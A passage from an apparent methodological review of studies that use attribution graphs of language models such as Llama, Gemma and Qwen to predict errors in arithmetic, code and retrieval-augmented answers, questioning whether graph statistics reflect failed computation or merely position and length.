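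Separating the levels doesn't remove the effect of position, though. In a problem with ten operators, the context for each step includes the prompt, that step and all the steps before it, so the total feature count grows from the first step to the last.

The type of step may also matter. Some steps carry out a calculation, while others restate the expression or announce the final answer. These types end in different tokens and probably have different error rates, so a classifier could improve its predictions a lot by recognising the type of step, without detecting any failure. This could also help explain the strong arithmetic results, since those solutions follow a regular format.

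The researchers also built graphs at the last token before each step, when the model had not yet written any of it. This experiment bears directly on whether the statistics record a failed computation.

| Problems | AUROC, graph from before the step | AUROC, graph from the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 68.66 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 85.95 | 92.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.32 | 70.17 |

For GSM8K, graphs built before a step predict errors as well as graphs built after it, and for arithmetic they retain most of the advantage over guessing. A graph built before the step can't contain traces of a calculation that goes wrong during the step. It may show that the model is already about to make a mistake, for example by choosing the wrong operation, or it may only identify situations in which mistakes are common, such as a late step in a long problem. The CRV paper concentrates on the improvement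 from the later graphs and suggests that signs of the error are more complete once the step is finished. But the later graphs also include the step's text, which gives the classifier more information about the step's length and type.

An attribution graph explains the model's next token, so even a graph from the end of a step doesn't directly trace the calculation within that step. After "7 * 14 = 98", for example, the graph explains what the model writes next, not how it arrived at 98 or why it chose to multiply. Features from the calculation appear in the graph only if they influence that next token.

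### When the labels themselves depend on position

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same approach to computer code, using nearly the same statistics. Zheng Zhao is a lead author of both papers. Gemma-2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, writes solutions to basic programming tasks in Python, Java and C++. The researchers build one graph for each line of code, with at most 8,192 feature nodes, and GPT-4o labels each line as correct or wrong.

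| Language | Lines | Wrong lines | AUROC, *CodeCircuit* | AUROC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 79.89 | 51.42 |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 68.06 | 57.52 |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 72.21 | 59.07 |

The labelling rule makes these results hard to interpret. GPT-4o's instructions are to mark as wrong any line that violates the task and every line after it. A correct "return low" at the end of a function is therefore labelled wrong if an earlier line violates the task. CRV avoids this problem by discarding the steps that follow an error.

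Under this rule, a line's position predicts its label. Suppose every program has ten lines, and each line has a 5% chance of introducing the first error. The first line would be labeled wrong in 5% of programs and the tenth in 40%. A classifier using only the line number would reach an AUROC of about 68, the same as the Java result. Position alone could therefore produce a score this high, but the real programs vary in length and in where errors occur, so this example doesn't show that position explains the results.

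The classifier can infer a line's position from the graph statistics. He and colleagues count the total number of active features in the original graph, before pruning. Each new line of code adds tokens, and each token adds active features, so the total tends to rise from line to line. He and colleagues skip prompts longer than 550 characters, which limits the range of lengths but does not remove this pattern. They report no control for length or line number.

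The paper reports that AUROC rises from about 80 to nearly 92 as Python programs grow from 10 lines to 30, and attributes this to richer internal activity in longer code. A line's position in the program would also make AUROC rise. In the invented example, the AUROC of the line number alone goes from 68 with 10 lines to 71 with 20 and 75 with 30, because the gap in error rate between the first and last lines grows.

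The total count alone is only a moderate predictor. He and colleagues report an effect size of 0.498 for it, meaning that the averages for correct and wrong lines are about half a standard deviation apart. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, this would give an AUROC of about 64. The paper reports no ablation, so it is unknown how much the count or the density adds to the full classifier.

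### Classifiers that fail on other tasks

If errors had a common structure, such as a sparse graph, a classifier trained on one type of problem should also find errors in another. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* tested this for every pair of problem types, and the table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
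|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

The Boolean and arithmetic classifiers have some success on each other's problems, but transfer to or from GSM8K is poor. In two cases the result is below 50, which is worse than guessing. The statistics that indicate an error in one set of problems must be uninformative in the other, or even indicate a correct answer.

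The researchers conclude that each kind of reasoning error has its own structural pattern, but differences in text length could also explain the results. For example, a decision tree might learn that arithmetic steps with more than 500,000 active features are more likely to be wrong. If word problems take more tokens, most GSM8K steps might exceed this number, and the rule would not distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones there, even if long texts cause errors in both tasks. Dividing counts by the number of tokens before testing transfer would help separate these explanations.

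On arithmetic and GSM8K, a classifier trained on all three kinds of problem together works nearly as well as one trained on that kind alone. This result also fits both explanations, because a classifier with examples from every set can learn a separate rule for each.

For code, He and colleagues describe transfer between programming languages as robust, but their numbers are modest.

| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
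|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.89 | 62.15 | 57.10 |
| Java | 55.42 | 68.06 | 59.33 |
| C++ | 53.18 | 58.74 | 72.21 |

Every transferred classifier beats the paper's only baseline for this comparison, the probability of the most likely token. On C++, however, the Java classifier beats the best baseline, which scores 59.07, by only 0.26 points, and the Python classifier scores below it. The model and the programming tasks are the same in all three languages, so a universal sign of faulty logic should transfer much better than this. Position should also transfer, at least in part, because the labelling rule is the same. The weak transfer therefore also counts against position as the whole explanation, unless differences in the number of tokens per line disrupt the positional signal.

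In the two-dimensional projection for code, He and colleagues describe correct lines as a dense group within the wider range of wrong ones, the reverse of the pattern in the earlier paper's reasoning data. The reversal may be a wording error, because they call their observation consistent with the earlier one and also mention a region with only correct lines.

### Denser graphs for correct answers

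*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that graph density differs between right and wrong answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Models often answer incorrectly even when these documents contain the answer, and the study uses attribution graphs of LLaMA-3 8B Instruct to investigate why.

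The nodes in these graphs are tokens rather than features. The software calculates attributions between transcoder features, then sums the attributions from one token to another into a single edge. A token with a hundred active features counts the same as one with a thousand, so the number of nodes doesn't reflect how many features are active. The paper's formal definition gives each token a separate node at each layer, but its description of how the graphs are built refers to one node per token.

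The design has some advantages over those of the other studies. It fixes the amount of retrieved text and uses 500 correct and 500 wrong answers for each of three sets of questions, all of which require combining facts from several passages. Each answer is labeled correct or wrong as a whole, so the labels don't depend on the position of a step.

On all three sets, correct answers have denser graphs and a higher average degree, with longer paths and less concentration on a single node. The paper reports the same pattern for a second model, Qwen-3 8B. This agrees with the CRV study's hypothesis that a sparse graph is a sign of failure. Graph size alone does not easily explain why density and average degree are both higher. At a fixed number of edges per node, a smaller graph is denser but has the same average degree, and at a fixed density, a larger graph has a higher average degree.

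Several of the six statistics that Guo and colleagues compare measure nearly the same thing, so the agreement among the six is less impressive than it looks. The average degree equals the density multiplied by $2(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Another statistic is the share of node triples with no edges among them. If edges were placed at random, with at most one per pair, this share would be about $(1-2D)^3$ for density $D$, or 51% at a density of 0.10 and 44% at 0.12. A difference in density therefore produces a difference in both the average degree and the share of triples without edges.

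The density values are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state which edges it keeps. It presents the comparison as radar charts, and the text gives no average values or measures of uncertainty.

Guo and colleagues do not control for answer length. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and these tokens are part of the graph. In one example, the model answers "Not mentioned", while the correct solution connects a region to a historical event and then gives its date. A solution with more steps has more tokens that a path can pass through, so longer paths may partly reflect longer answers. Questions that need more steps are also likely to be harder, which could work in the opposite direction.

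The study then trains a neural network on the graphs to detect wrong answers. The network receives density and the other summary statistics, along with each node's type and connections. It also adds up values over all the nodes, which gives it information about the graph's size. On average, it is 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer is correct. It is unclear whether this figure is in percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. The paper does not compare the network with one that is not given density or one that is given only the length.

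### What changing single features can establish

All three studies support their statistics with interventions. Unlike a correlation, a successful intervention can show that something in the graph caused an error, but it provides evidence only about what the researchers changed.

In one example from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Llama has to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly adds 5 and 9, but then multiplies 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flags the step, and the statistics that matter most to its prediction show an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers trace this to a single feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature's activation to zero, Llama adds 7 to get 21 and reaches the correct answer, 147.

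A second example works in the other direction. For (-(5+(4*9))), Llama correctly gets 41 for the sum inside the brackets but then calculates −1 − 41 = −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature makes it multiply 41 by −1 and answer −41.

Both examples suggest that the graph can help a researcher find a relevant feature, but there are only two, and the study reports no control with other features of similar strength. Birardi and Paulo found that intervening on even random sets of features usually removed a model's original answer. Reaching the correct answer is stronger evidence than losing the wrong one, but an arithmetic expression allows only a few plausible next operations, so suppressing the model's choice will sometimes lead to the right one.

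Both examples are evidence about the activation of a particular feature, and activation is in the group of statistics that mattered most in the ablation. They don't test density or feature counts. Switching off one of the 4,096 features active on a token hardly changes the count, and the errors disappeared without anyone deliberately changing the number of edges.

In a code example from He and colleagues, the model writes a search function with "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1", which can cause an endless loop. Setting one feature to zero corrects the line. They interpret the feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic, but this is again a single case without a random control.

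Guo and colleagues tested an intervention on many more cases. They noticed that wrong answers involve less attribution among the question's tokens in early layers and more attribution from the question to parts of the answer that match the retrieved text. They therefore strengthened attention within the question, reduced early attention to the retrieved text, and strengthened attention between the question and the model's own words in later layers. On 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They report no control that rescales attention elsewhere by similar amounts. The result supports their account of how models use the question, but they didn't set out to change density and don't report whether it changed.

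### Failures that leave the graph's size unchanged

A model can also err by giving weight to the wrong part of the prompt, which need not change the graph's size or density. In the seven-node example, F1 receives +3 from E1 and +1 from E2. Swapping these two weights would not change F1's activation or the graph's nodes, number of edges or density. But E1's influence score would fall from 0.525 to 0.175, and E2's would rise from 0.325 to 0.675. If E1 were the word that should determine the answer, this would be a serious failure that would not show up in any count.

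Failures of this kind seem to be common. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines failures on four public benchmarks covering instructions, agent tasks, mathematics and code, and this is the most frequent pattern it identifies. In one case, the user asks for a text without commas, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction does not count against writing a comma in this model, but it clearly does in Qwen3-4B.

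The graphs in this study explain a more specific event than those in CRV, which explain the token after a finished step. The researchers look for the first token at which the answer goes wrong and for an alternative that would have led the model back to a correct answer. They then attribute the difference between the two logits, so the graph explains the mistake. Most failures can't be analyzed this way, because a suitable pair of tokens exists for only 17% to 21% of them on three of the benchmarks and for 40.7% in mathematics.

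Tan and colleagues also build their graphs differently, without transcoders. Each node is the whole hidden state for one token at one layer, and the edges are calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing a score backwards through a network. They remove nodes with a relevance below 0.01, then prune each layer's edges with a cumulative threshold of 0.85. These graphs have no features to count, and their densities are not comparable with those of feature graphs. The data also consist entirely of failures, so they can't show whether a statistic separates wrong answers from right ones.

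On three of the four benchmarks, attribution to the input tokens reveals most failures without a graph. On the fourth, mathematics, many failures remain unexplained even with a graph. Tan and colleagues suspect that numerical errors require a finer analysis than whole hidden states allow. CRV, by contrast, performs best on arithmetic. Its classifier may detect something that these coarser graphs miss, or it may benefit from the regular format of the solutions.

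Part of the study shows how researchers could control for length and difficulty. Tan and colleagues give larger models the same text that led the smallest model to an error, and check whether the larger models also prefer the wrong token. The tokens, problem and position are the same in every comparison, so none of them can explain a difference between the models. They also run this test on successive training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think.

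Their finding from this comparison is weaker than the design. When a larger model avoids the error, the total attribution to the prompt shifts towards the correct token. But the attribution divides up the difference between the two logits, so it must shift when that difference does. Feature counts and density don't have this problem, because neither is a share of the logit difference. But comparing them across checkpoints would require transcoders that work equally well for every checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in the graph could come from the transcoders instead of the model.
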